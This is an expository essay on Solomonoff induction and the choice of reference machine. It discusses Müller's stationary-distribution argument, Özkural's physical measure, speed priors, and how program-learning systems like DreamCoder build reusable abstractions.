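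Which of two functions has the shorter program can also depend on the language. In Tromp's code, the operation S from combinatory logic takes 23 bits, while the function that returns its input takes four. In a code for combinatory logic that writes 1 for "apply", 00 for S and 01 for K, S takes two bits, while the function that returns its input must be built as S K K, which takes eight.

Measuring each machine in its own language would avoid choosing a common one, but it's easy to cheat. Take the gruesome machine G, which expects emeralds to turn blue after the tenth, and build a machine V out of it:

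- If a program starts with 0, V drops the 0 and starts again with the remaining bits.
- If a program starts with 1, V runs the remaining bits as G would.

The single bit 0 is a self-interpreter for V, because V treats whatever follows the 0 as if the 0 weren't there. This self-interpreter is 231 bits shorter than the one for Tromp's machine. But V makes the same predictions as G, because when we feed V coin flips, it discards any leading zeros and the first 1, then passes the rest to G, and those remaining flips are still random.

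If people first agree on a language to measure in, requiring a machine's interpreter to be small limits how much the machine can shorten any program. By the invariance theorem, a machine whose interpreter takes 232 bits in that language can't make any program more than 232 bits shorter than it would be in that language. Requiring a small interpreter excludes a machine with an encyclopedia built in, but not G, because adding the rule about ten zeros to an ordinary machine probably takes only a few dozen bits.

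### Weighting machines by how easily others imitate them

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tries to avoid picking a single machine by averaging over all universal machines. His average would give little weight to the unnatural ones, which he expects to be hard to imitate.

His example compares a "nice" machine, such as a simple Turing machine, with a "bad" one. If the bad machine's program is 0, it prints a certain string of a million coin flips. If the program starts with 1, it runs the rest of the program as the nice machine would. The nice machine gives this string a probability of about 2^-1,000,000, and the bad one gives it more than 1/2. The bad machine can imitate the nice one with a single extra bit, but the nice machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one.

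Müller turns this asymmetry into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine. Fixing the first bit of that machine's input gives a new machine, which treats its input as the original would treat that bit followed by the input. At least one of the two possible bits gives another universal machine. If both do, a coin flip determines which machine comes next; if only one does, the walk moves to that machine.

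The walk has a good chance of stepping from the bad machine to the nice one, but almost never goes the other way. Müller hoped to weight each machine by the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. Mathematicians call these shares a stationary distribution because another step doesn't change them.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists over all universal machines. He constructed an infinite series of machines, M1, M2, M3, ..., in which each Mi reads i bits, then becomes an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros and the next machine in the series otherwise. Every machine in the series is universal, because i zeros turn Mi into an ordinary universal machine.

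A walk that starts at M1 moves to M2 with probability 1/2, from there to M3 with probability 3/4, then to M4 with probability 7/8, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the walk about a 29% chance of following the series forever and never returning to M1. Since every universal machine can imitate every other one, the walk can reach M1 from anywhere. It therefore spends a zero share of its time at each machine in the long run, so the shares can't add up to 1.

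We could leave out machines like these. Müller shows that some infinite collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one of them, every machine restarts as a fixed universal machine U whenever a certain string u appears in its input. If u is ten bits long, the walk always has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at U ten steps later, so it keeps returning to U. But someone has to choose u and U, and the weights depend on that choice.

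Müller's other proof explains why this keeps happening. Suppose we apply the same reversible rule to every machine's output, such as "swap 0 and 1 everywhere after the tenth bit". If machine C can imitate machine D with some program, the altered C can imitate the altered D with the same program. So a method that uses only which machines imitate which cannot distinguish the altered machines from the originals.

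This rule turns a row of zeros into ten zeros followed by ones. So for every machine on which "green" is simple, there is another on which "grue" is just as simple, and the second machine is as easy to imitate as the first. Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen" are in the same position relative to English speakers.

Any weights based on imitation over all universal machines must therefore also give a string the same probability as each of its renamed versions. A string has infinitely many of these, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each must be zero.

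Müller thinks every other attempt to get rid of the choice of machine will fail as well. Physicists measuring the complexity of a gas's state can write down the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and each format is a reversible rearrangement of the other. So here, choosing how to encode the data has the same effect as choosing a machine.

Müller doesn't prove this broader claim, and he may be overstating it. His argument works against any method that treats all renamings alike. But there might be a reason from outside mathematics to prefer certain outputs over their renamed versions, and physics is the obvious place to look for one.

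### The universe as the reference machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. Eray Özkural defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that emits it. A machine M with volume V(M) then gets a weight proportional to

e^(−λV(M)),

where λ is a positive number that determines how quickly the weights fall as machines get larger. To predict, we would add up the weights of all the machines whose messages begin with the data, just as Solomonoff adds up the weights of programs.

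Özkural claims that this measure doesn't depend on anyone's choices and always corresponds well to the physical complexity of whatever produced the data. An artificial language might need a longer description of a physical system, which would lead to more errors, and these matter most when there are few data.

He admits that the definition is too abstract to use until somebody connects it to physical law and specifies what counts as emitting a message. He also admits that even ordinary things would take long descriptions, because the universe is the lowest-level computer there is, and that physicists don't yet have a complete account of how it works at that level.

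The definition also involves more choices than Özkural suggests. He favors Planck units and says that λ = 1 would be unbiased, although a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. A cubic nanometer contains more than 10^77 Planck volumes, so with λ = 1, enlarging a machine by one cubic nanometer would add a penalty of more than 10^77 bits. The loss bound would then be useless for any record people could ever collect. Someone therefore has to choose a much smaller λ, and that choice determines how strongly the method prefers simple explanations. Özkural also offers six other measures, based on energy and on action (energy multiplied by time), which are not guaranteed to rank messages in the same order as volume does.

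Renaming the symbols is a problem here too. Özkural imagines a machine that emits photons and a sensor that assigns a symbol to each frequency. If the sensor assigns the symbols differently, the smallest machine that emits a given message may change.

Özkural does have a better reply to grue than Müller had, though. A sensor that switches its labels on a certain date needs a clock, and a clock takes up space. If we include the sensor in the volume, "green" is simpler than "grue" for a reason that doesn't depend on English. Özkural's formula counts only the machine that emits the message, but he could change it to include the sensor.

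But the proposal wouldn't satisfy Kaye. The smallest machine that outputs the film of the mirror experiment might contain a light and a real mirror. The universe would then supply the law of reflection as a primitive, so nobody would need to program it.

### Solomonoff's defense of subjectivity

Solomonoff stopped looking for an objective machine. In *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications* (2009), he recalls thinking for quite some time that the dependence on the reference machine was a serious flaw. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

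By 2009, Solomonoff was calling subjectivity "a desirable feature". Statisticians know some things before they see the data, whatever method they use, and in his method the reference machine encodes that knowledge. He expected program lengths not to vary widely between most of the machines people might consider. But he acknowledged that the differences can change the results considerably when samples are small, as they often are in artificial intelligence.

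The mirror experiment shows why he might want this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the code relating the two arms of the V takes 600 bits on a machine with only addition and comparison, and 60 bits on a machine with some geometry built in. The code saves about 5.6 bits per picture, so 20 pictures save about 113. That is more than the 60 bits of code on the second machine but far less than the 600 on the first. On the first machine, the lab would need more than 100 pictures before the savings exceeded the length of the code.

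Saving 540 bits also lowers Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error by about 187.

Accepting this defense means conceding much of the critics' case. If the lab finds the relation in 20 pictures only because someone built in geometry, that person deserves much of the credit. A designer can also build in a mistake as easily as knowledge, as G's designer did by building in what was in effect great confidence about blue emeralds.

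Özkural suggests keeping the knowledge in a separate memory that a neutral machine can consult. This gives the same probabilities as building the knowledge into the machine, but lets other people look at the memory and see what the designer assumed.

### Choosing a machine means choosing weights

How much of the knowledge is in the machine? A theorem that Sterkenburg presents, based on work by Wood and colleagues and his own earlier work, makes it possible to say. There are two ways to construct a universal prior:

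- Choose a universal machine and feed it coin flips.
- List all the semi-computable semi-measures, which are the hypotheses in Solomonoff and Levin's approach, and choose a computable rule that gives each one a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1.

The representation theorem states that both constructions produce exactly the same set of priors. (It requires some technical conditions on how the list numbers the hypotheses.)

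Generating codes by coin flips gives a hypothesis with a ten-bit code a weight of 2^-10. We can also give a hypothesis any weight we want by choosing its codes. For a weight of 3/8, for example, we assign it one two-bit code and one three-bit code, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

The critics are right that the encoding contains knowledge, and we can measure that knowledge in bits. If a hypothesis has weight 2^-60 on one machine and 2^-600 on another, the first machine favors it by 540 bits, and the upper bound on the inductor's extra loss is lower on the first machine by the same amount.

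No machine can give a large head start to every concept that might turn out to be useful, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. At most 1,024 hypotheses, for example, can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more. Even G has to make every other program one bit longer to favor its switch after ten emeralds.

However, a head start is always relative to some other machine. The machine with geometry contains 540 bits more about mirrors than the one without, but we can't say how much either contains in total. That would require comparing them with a machine that has no knowledge at all, and none of the proposals above has identified one. Kaye's claim that all the knowledge was there beforehand is still wrong for any hypothesis with a small starting weight, because it takes data to raise that weight.

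### Does Solomonoff induction support Occam's razor?

Solomonoff induction favors short programs and comes with a convergence guarantee. Defenders often cite these two facts to argue that it justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the guarantee.

The proof of convergence uses only dominance, which requires every hypothesis to have some positive weight. It doesn't matter which ones get more. If we swap the weights of "repeat 01", at 12 bits, and a complicated hypothesis of 500 bits, the mixture still dominates both and still learns an alternating sequence.

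The representation theorem also holds for a loaded coin, provided the machine's codes still have a positive probability, so loaded coins lead to the same set of priors as fair ones. But a loaded coin can make a longer program far more probable than a shorter one. If the coin lands on 0 nine times out of ten, a program of 20 zeros has a probability of about 12%, while a program of five ones has a probability of 1 in 100,000. This makes the connection between the priors and short programs look even weaker.

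Sterkenburg also points out that any predictor prefers short descriptions in *some* code, because we can always design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor considers probable. So someone who is sure that emeralds will turn blue can also claim to be following Occam's razor.

A defender could correctly answer that every universal prior has to favor simplicity to some extent. There are infinitely many hypotheses, and their weights add up to at most 1, so only finitely many can have a weight above one in a million, or above any other positive number. All the hypotheses beyond some point on the list therefore get very little weight, however we assign it. But we can still rearrange the first billion hypotheses in any way we like, and those probably include most of the ones people care about.

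A better reply is that simplicity also governs how soon the inductor learns a hypothesis, which matters as well as convergence. When we swapped the weights, the upper bound on the inductor's loss on an alternating sequence rose from 12 bits to 500. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because other members of the mixture also predict alternation, including the entire prior of an ordinary machine. A lab with 20 pictures has too little data to rely on eventual convergence, so the weights matter a great deal.

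This reply seems right to me about speed, but it doesn't fully justify Occam's razor. Weights that favor short programs lead to fast learning if the processes that generate our data have short programs on the chosen machine. If those processes mostly had long programs on that machine, other weights would do better. Whether the world is simple in a given language is an empirical question that dominance doesn't answer. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a "most natural" machine look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the data, and that people would do better to examine which assumptions they are making.

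The defenders' case for abstraction also depends on speed. Suppose one program defines "angle" once and refers to it a thousand times, and another spells out the calculation every time. If both make the same predictions, they count as the same hypothesis for convergence, and the inductor would eventually learn it even if the mixture contained only the longer program. Defining "angle" once gives the hypothesis more initial weight, so the inductor needs fewer pictures to learn it.

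## How could a universal prior learn an abstraction from data?

Defining a component shortens a program only if the data call for the component often enough. Each bit saved doubles the program's weight.

### When a definition pays for itself

Suppose a component takes b bits to write out, and a program needs it n times. Writing it out every time costs nb bits. Defining it once costs b bits for the component and d bits of overhead for marking off the definition and naming it. Each call then costs r bits, for a total of

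b + d + nr.

Let b be 40, d be 10 and r be 6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Uses | Bits if written out | Bits if defined once | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 56 | 2^16 to 1 against the definition |
| 2 | 80 | 62 | 2^18 to 1 in favor of it |
| 3 | 120 | 68 | 2^52 to 1 in favor |
| 10 | 400 | 110 | 2^290 to 1 in favor |

The definition saves bits when n is greater than (b + d)/(b − r), which is about 1.5 here, so two uses are enough. An 8-bit component with the same overhead would need ten uses. A 6-bit component would never save bits, because calling it takes as many bits as writing it out.

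(The uses don't have to be identical. If the component takes an input, such as the direction of a beam of light, the program has to specify that input each time with or without a definition, so the comparison comes out the same.)

All of these programs print the data seen so far, but they give different probabilities to what comes next. Once the machine has printed the data, the program bits it hasn't read yet are still coin flips. If it has already read the definition, six flips are enough to call the component again, which happens with probability 2^-6. Otherwise, the flips have to spell out the whole component, which happens with probability 2^-40.

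If these are the only two ways of producing the data, the inductor's log loss is about 40 bits for the first use, 22 for the second and 6 for each later use. This is discovery in sense (b), because the inductor has acquired a reusable component that lets it describe later data in fewer bits.

### A definition works like a new language

Let V be a machine like the reference machine U, except that it has the component as a primitive. Let i be the interpreter that makes U behave like V, and let |i| be its length in bits. In the example, i is the definition with its overhead, so |i| is 50.

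Programs for U that start with i contribute 2^-|i| · M_V(x) to the total M_U(x). After data x, V's share of the mixture is therefore

s(x) = 2^-|i| · M_V(x) / M_U(x).

Before any data, M_V and M_U are both 1, so V's share is 2^-50. Each new bit multiplies that share by V's probability for the bit divided by U's. This is the ordinary rule for updating a mixture, which Sterkenburg writes out for any pool of predictors. V's share grows whenever V predicts a bit better than the mixture as a whole does.

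In the example, each use of the component raises the odds on V against the rest of the mixture by 34 bits, a factor of about 17 billion. The odds start at 2^-50, rise to 2^-16 after one use, and reach 2^18 after two. V then has more than 99.999% of the mixture's weight, although the machine has not changed.

U's next prediction is an average of V's prediction, with weight s(x), and the prediction of the other programs, with weight 1 − s(x). The probabilities that U and V give to any future event therefore differ by at most 1 − s(x). When s(x) is close to 1, U predicts almost exactly as V does.

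The component can be useful even when its share is well below 1. By dominance, U's total loss on all later data exceeds V's by at most −log2 s(x) bits, which is one bit for a share of one half and about ten bits for a share of one in a thousand. The interpreter's 50 bits were the most the inductor could lose by starting with U instead of V, and as V's share rises, more of that loss has already occurred.

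The inductor can also lose a component it has learned. A six-bit call takes up 1/64 of V's possible codes, which makes every other instruction about 0.02 bits longer. If the component is no longer useful for encoding the data, these extra bits add up. A program can avoid them by dropping the definition after its last use. If the code for that takes 20 bits, dropping the definition saves as many bits as it adds after about 900 more instructions.

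### Conditional complexity and the chain rule

We can also describe this using the *conditional complexity* K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as an extra input. K(y|x) is much smaller than K(y) if x contains most of the information needed to produce y, and about the same if x doesn't help.

The *chain rule* says that

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1).

Here K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings, and x* is the shortest program for x. O(1) stands for a number of bits that depends on the reference machine but not on x or y. The rule uses x* because it contains slightly more information than x. Running x* gives x, and counting its bits gives K(x), which no program can compute from x alone. If the input is x instead of x*, the rule holds up to a logarithmic term.

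The easy half of the rule is that we can describe both strings by giving x* and then the shortest program that gets from x* to y, with a fixed piece of code to join them. The other half is that no description of the pair can be much shorter than this.

Here is a sketch of the proof. Any program for a pair (x,y) becomes a program for x if it leaves out y. If each program has weight 2^-length, the coding theorem says that all the programs for a finite string together weigh at most a constant times as much as the shortest one. So the sum of 2^-K(x,y) over every possible y is at most a constant times 2^-K(x). Dividing each term by that bound gives numbers that add up to at most 1, which we can treat as probabilities of y given x. Since x* supplies K(x), a program can approximate these probabilities from below, which is enough to construct a code for y. The code takes about K(x,y) − K(x) bits,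 so K(y|x*) can't be much larger.

In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) find it remarkable that the rule holds for individual strings. The corresponding rule in Shannon's theory of communication is about averages over a random source, where individual differences can cancel out.

For the universal prior, the corresponding rule is exact. The loss on x followed by y is the loss on x plus the further loss on y after x. In the example with the 40-bit component, two uses cost 62 bits, of which the first accounts for 40 and the second for 22. (On a real machine, the O(1) term could easily be larger than these numbers, so the chain rule is informative only about bigger components.)

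In the mirror experiment, suppose again that relating the two arms of the V takes 600 bits of code on a machine with only addition and comparison, but 60 bits if some geometry is available. After 1,000 pictures, the programs with most of the weight contain this geometry. The lab then shows the inductor a film of billiard balls bouncing off a cushion, in which working out the outgoing path from the incoming one also saves 5.6 bits per picture.

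An inductor that hadn't seen the mirror would need 108 pictures of billiards before the 600 bits of code saved as many bits as they added. One that has seen it needs about 60 bits, plus perhaps 10 to make the earlier code callable, and saves that many after 13 pictures. It gets this head start from the first film, whereas in Solomonoff's defense of subjectivity a designer had to supply one like it.

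The chain rule also works with x and y swapped, so

K(y) − K(y|x*) = K(x) − K(x|y*) + O(1).

Seeing the mirror film first saves as many bits on the billiards film as the reverse order would save on the mirror film, up to a constant. The order of the films therefore makes almost no difference to the total number of bits an ideal inductor needs.

### Memory and abstraction

A low conditional complexity doesn't always indicate an abstraction. If the second film were a copy of the first, K(y|x*) would be close to zero, but the inductor would only have to repeat the first film. Similarly, we could define V as a machine that prints the first film whenever its program starts with 0. V's share might become large, but V wouldn't help with billiards.

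To tell learning a shared component from copying, we need data that have little in common besides that component. Suppose five films, of mirrors, billiards, echoes, ripples and bouncing tennis balls, each need the same 600 bits of geometry. Describing them separately takes 3,000 bits for geometry, while describing them together takes 600, plus overhead and the calls to the shared geometry. Copying can't account for this saving because no film contains another.

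In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Zhengmian Hu (2025) tries to turn this kind of saving into a definition of a concept. Hu treats all of an agent's experience as one string and its concepts as other strings, and requires that a short program can recover any one of these strings from the rest. Hu then measures how many extra bits it takes to describe the parts separately instead of describing the whole.

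One of Hu's examples is Venus, which Greek astronomers once treated as two objects, the morning star and the evening star. If an orbit takes 400 bits to describe, two separate orbits take 800, while one orbit and a statement that both stars follow it take perhaps 420. Merging the two concepts is an improvement because it saves about 380 bits. Hu would assign new observations to whichever concept describes them in the fewest additional bits, so concepts can grow, split or merge.

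This explains well why the boundaries of concepts move. But requiring the strings to fit together does little to pick out good concepts. Hu points out that we can always complete a set of strings by adding one that contains all the others, which would make an entire diary a concept. We therefore have to rely mostly on the measure of waste, which nobody can compute exactly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity.

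### Is selecting a program the same as creating one?

A critic can object that the inductor hasn't created anything, because the program containing the definition was in the mixture from the start. Critical rationalists contrast this process with conjecture.

Consider a person who makes conjectures in the crudest possible way. She flips a coin to write a program, runs it, and throws it away if its output conflicts with the data. Then she starts again. Each guess has a probability of M(x) of producing x, and among the guesses that do, the fraction that continue with b is

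M(xb) / M(x).

These are exactly the Solomonoff inductor's predictions, though she would need unlimited time to make them because she can't always tell whether a program that has stopped printing will start again. She wrote each program herself, and until then it was only a possibility. Either this counts as creation, and the inductor arrives at the same programs in the same proportions without it, or it doesn't, and adding a selection step to blind guessing isn't enough to make it creative.

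Similarly, a gene with 1,000 bases is one of 4^1000 possible sequences. We could describe a procedure for listing them all, but few people would conclude from this that evolution has never produced anything new.

Scientists don't guess blindly, as a critical rationalist would point out, because their guesses respond to a problem and build on what they know. The inductor's later guesses aren't blind in that sense either. After the mirror film, the unread part of a heavily weighted program is still random, but the machine now reads it in a language that includes geometry. A guess that relates the paths of a billiard ball takes about 70 coin flips in that language, compared with 600 before.

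Hu restates a theorem that processing a string can't increase its information about another string by more than the processing rule contributes. So if a scientist or a machine works by computable rules, any information its theory has about the world must come from the data or from what it started with. Random guesses can add bits, but without evidence to select among the guesses, those bits match the world only by luck.

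So the objection is right that the inductor selects, but selection is compatible with discovery in sense (b).

The ideal inductor does not need to search. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff describes how Ray Solomonoff proposed to find good theories using a search procedure due to Levin and a measure of difficulty called *conceptual jump size*, the time needed to test a candidate divided by its probability.

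Reusable components can make these jumps much smaller. Finding a 600-bit routine by blind guessing takes about 2^600 trials, or 10^180. If the routine consists of twenty 30-bit parts, and the searcher can find and keep them one at a time, it takes about 20 · 2^30 trials, or 20 billion. But this works only if each part improves the description of some data by itself, which gives the searcher a reason to keep it. If the parts are useless until all twenty are in place, the searcher still has to find the whole routine at once.

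### Components that only save time

The universal prior weights programs by their length in bits, regardless of how long they take to run. A component that makes a program faster without making it shorter therefore gains no weight, and it loses weight if its definition takes extra bits.

Many human concepts seem to be of this kind. In chess, a "fork" is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Suppose the data are games between two perfect players. A program can predict whether each move wins, loses or draws by applying the rules and searching every continuation, so it doesn't need the concept of a fork. People need it because they can't search that far.

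Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, made a related complaint, that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A natural solution is to charge for time. Levin's version of complexity, Kt, is the smallest value of

|p| + log2 t

over all programs p that output the string, where |p| is the length of p and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit.

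Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is based on a search that goes through all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the probability. The halving follows a postulate in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

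Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that follows Kt more directly. It gives each program a weight of

2^-|p| / t.

They also showed that Schmidhuber's prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weights of 2^(−2|p|)/t.

These formulas reward speed much less than the name "speed prior" suggests. Suppose a component takes 40 bits to define and doesn't shorten anything else. On Filan and colleagues' prior, it offsets its added length only if it makes the program 2^40 (about a trillion) times faster. A thousandfold speedup offsets only ten bits. On Schmidhuber's prior, the program has to become about 2^80 times faster, because length counts twice. *The New AI* describes this prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest, which is misleading for a record of fixed length.

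Chess shows how weak the penalty is. It has roughly 10^44 legal positions, so under Filan and colleagues' prior, a program that works through all of them is penalized by about 150 bits. To get more weight, a program with concepts such as "fork" would have to predict just as well with no more than about 150 bits of extra code, which seems very unlikely.

Time matters more when it grows quickly with the length of the data. If the component reduces the running time on n bits of data from 2^n steps to n^2, the time saved outweighs the component's 40 bits once n reaches 52. If it only reduces the running time from n^3 to n^2, n must reach about a trillion. Filan and colleagues prove that programs contribute a vanishing share of the prior in the long run if their running time grows faster than that of some other program for the same sequence. So a speed prior will eventually favor a component that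 avoids an exponential search, but it may never favor one that makes every step ten times faster.

The penalty also makes little difference to prediction. If a 500-bit program takes a trillion steps to print a million bits of data, the total loss on those data is at most about 540 bits, compared with 500 under the ordinary universal prior. Filan and colleagues show that this extra loss grows only logarithmically with the length of the data if a program can compute the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the length bounds the number of steps.

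In return, a computer can calculate these priors to any accuracy. But the time needed can be exponential in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for the variant, so neither is practical. Filan and colleagues use a version of Putnam's diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate either prior in polynomial time.

Learning a language still works under these priors. The proof that the variant predicts well splits programs into an interpreter and a program for the interpreted machine, as we did with U and V. But an interpreted machine runs more slowly, so V must now offset this slowdown as well as the length of i.

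Ronneburger proved in 2004 that the chain rule doesn't hold for Kt, according to *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The classical proof of the rule relies on exhaustive search, which adds no complexity when only program length counts, but Kt also counts running time.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the likely reason with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose x is a random string of 1,000 bits, y is a scrambled version of it, also 1,000 bits long, and the only way to unscramble y is to try every possible x. The scrambling program is 100 bits long and runs for a million steps, which add another 20 bits. A learner that sees x first needs 1,000 bits for x and 120 for y. A learner that sees y first needs about 1,000 bits for y and then about 1,000 more for x, because the time spent searching through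 2^1000 strings adds as many bits as writing x out. If running time added no bits, both orders would need about 1,100 bits, because "try every string until one scrambles to y" is a short program.

So when time is limited, the order of the lessons can matter. Showing students the components before the results can save them a great deal of work, although the ideal inductor would gain almost nothing from this order.

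Defenders of the ordinary universal prior can partly answer this objection. When people play chess, their moves depend on what they notice. They see forks and miss quiet moves that a full search would find. A program that predicts their moves therefore needs something like "fork" to save bits, not time. The same is true of other data produced by people who use shortcuts. But the objection still holds for data from sources that don't use shortcuts, because an ideal inductor doesn't benefit from a concept that only saves time.

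### Many components at once

In the derivation with U and V, a single component ended up with nearly all the weight in the mixture. Real data might instead spread the weight across many programs with different components, none of which gets a large share.

For example, one program for the mirror film might use angles, another slopes, and a third the distance of each arm from the middle of the picture. Suppose there are a thousand such programs, each with a share of one in a thousand. By the bound on later losses, the inductor will then lose at most about ten bits more than the best of them, no matter how much data follows. If they all make the same predictions, keeping them all adds no loss.

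This kind of spreading is mathematically possible. For a finite string that a program prints before halting, the coding theorem guarantees that the shortest program has at least a fixed fraction of the total weight. But the sum M(x) also includes programs that print x and keep going, and Filan and colleagues note that Gács showed in 1983 that this sum can exceed the weight of its shortest program by more than any constant factor.

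This makes it harder to say which abstraction the inductor has learned. We could group the programs whose components do the same job and add up their shares, but no general procedure can determine whether two pieces of code always give the same results. Sense (b) doesn't require this grouping, because M(xy)/M(x) measures the saving for the mixture as a whole.

The components' predictions may also diverge when the data change. If the rule about distances from the middle is 100 bits shorter than the one about angles, it has 2^100 times as much weight while the mirror is flat. When the lab starts tilting the mirror, the inductor predicts poorly at first and may lose up to about 100 bits more than the angle program before that program takes over. At 5.6 bits per picture, this takes about 18 pictures. The inductor had learned the shortest component that fit the pictures it had seen, and if the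 lab never tilts the mirror, the data never favor the rule about angles.

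## What happens when working programs build their own vocabulary?

The ideal inductor weighs every program at once, but a computer has to try them one after another. Reusable components help a computer mainly by bringing longer programs within reach of its search. Several researchers have built systems that collect such components, so we can look at what the systems found and how much of it their designers had supplied.

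### Solved problems that change the code

*A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability* (Solomonoff, 1989) starts with a machine that has a small set of concepts and trains it on a carefully designed sequence of problems. Solomonoff calls a system of this kind "The Baby Machine" in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*. The machine first solves very simple problems and uses the solutions to work out a new probability distribution over programs. That distribution guides its search for solutions to harder problems, and those solutions change the distribution again.

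Suppose each instruction takes six bits, and the solution to an easy problem is a routine of five instructions, or 30 bits. The solution to a harder problem uses this routine three times, along with four other instructions. A program that defines the routine once takes 82 bits: 30 for the routine, 10 for overhead, 18 for the three calls and 24 for the other instructions. If the machine already has a six-bit code for the routine, the program takes only 42 bits. Blind guessing then needs about 2^42 trials instead of 2^82, a trillion times fewer.

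The ideal inductor gets the same benefit just by updating on the earlier problem, but a search program gets it only if its designer has written a rule for reusing components from that problem.

A thousandfold speedup lets a computer search programs that are only about ten bits longer, which is less than two of the instructions in the example. Solomonoff thought faster computers had made the training sequence of problems much easier to write, because the machine could make larger jumps from one problem to the next, but with so small a gain, the person who arranges the problems must still keep those jumps small. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes the training sequence as a way of putting problem-solving information into the machine, which is close to Kaye's complaint.

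In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) designed a version for desktop computers that uses the programming language Scheme as its reference machine, and implemented much of it. After solving a problem, the system can adjust the probabilities of its grammar rules, reuse the whole solution, and pick out idioms and subprograms that occur often. Özkural reports that these updates worked as expected, but only on toy problems.

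Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) got further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 30 disks, the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves. By reusing earlier solutions, his system found an opening stretch of program that changed the probabilities of the instructions after it and made the search 1,000 times faster. This opening serves the same purpose as a definition at the start of a program for a universal machine, but the speedup again amounts to only about ten bits.

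### DreamCoder's cycle

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known system of this type. It repeats a cycle of three phases named after waking and sleeping.

In the waking phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, trying the most probable programs first. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.

In the abstraction phase, it looks for components that these solutions share. It chooses the library that minimizes

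(bits to describe the library) + (bits to describe each task's solution using that library).

This is the break-even calculation for definitions, applied to a whole collection of programs. DreamCoder may also rewrite a solution first, which helps it find structure that two programs share even when they have no long stretch of code in common. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. Rewritten in the right way, both contain "do this to each item", a function programmers call *map*. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite these programs, but Ellis and colleagues found a compact way to represent them all, so the system can search them in minutes.

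In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains a neural network to guess which components a task will need. Half of the training examples are tasks DreamCoder has solved. The other half come from random programs built from the library, so the supply of practice problems is unlimited.

The network is necessary because a bigger library shortens programs but also adds choices at each step. The difficulty of the search is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program takes 32 steps with ten choices at each, which makes 10^32 candidates. If 20 new components reduce the program to five steps, there are 30 choices at each, and 30^5 is about 24 million candidates. A network that narrows the 30 choices to five plausible ones leaves 3,125.

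Unlike Solomonoff induction, DreamCoder selects a single library instead of keeping a weighted mixture, discards all but a few solutions, and never tries most programs.

### How far the discoveries were from the primitives

Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder 218 problems about lists of numbers, each with 15 input-output examples, and used half for training and half for testing. Its primitives included *map* and *fold*, which combines the items of a list one at a time, as in a sum. DreamCoder first built *filter*, which keeps only the items that meet a condition. It used *filter* to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, used that function to build one that finds the nth largest, and used the nth-largest function to sort.

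The sorting program takes five function calls with the library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. In the original primitives, it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

So sorting was expressible from the beginning, but too far away to find by search. Each step toward it was short, and each was worth keeping because some other training problems needed it. DreamCoder tackles its tasks in random order, so it didn't need people to arrange them in a sequence, as Solomonoff's proposal did. But people still chose a set of tasks that contained the intermediate steps.

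The drawing experiments are weaker evidence of discovery. DreamCoder had to write programs that move a pen to reproduce 160 pictures, half of which were for testing. Its library came to include routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and one for radial symmetry that repeats any drawing around a center. But its primitives already included loops and arithmetic on distances and angles, and Kaye says that somebody has to build in "angle" beforehand. With these primitives, a polygon takes only a short loop that draws a line, turns and repeats.

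In the physics experiment, DreamCoder had to find 60 laws and identities from numerical examples of each. The laws and identities came from formula sheets that students use for exams. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and a few list operations such as *map* and *fold*, and after eight cycles it had learned 93% of them, or about 56 of the 60 laws and identities. Along the way, it built the sum of two vectors, the length of a vector and the inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results). It also built a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

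Ellis and colleagues gave the system examples that already consisted of the relevant quantities in numerical form, so their claim that it "rediscovers" classical physics is too generous. Somebody had worked out that gravity depends on masses and distances, not on color or temperature, and had left everything else out. As with the table of mirror angles, only the relation remained to be found. The examples also used Planck units, in which the constants in both laws equal 1.

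Still, the inner product is a case of discovery in sense (b), acquiring a reusable component. It was neither a primitive nor a column in the data, and DreamCoder kept it because it shortened the solutions to several tasks.

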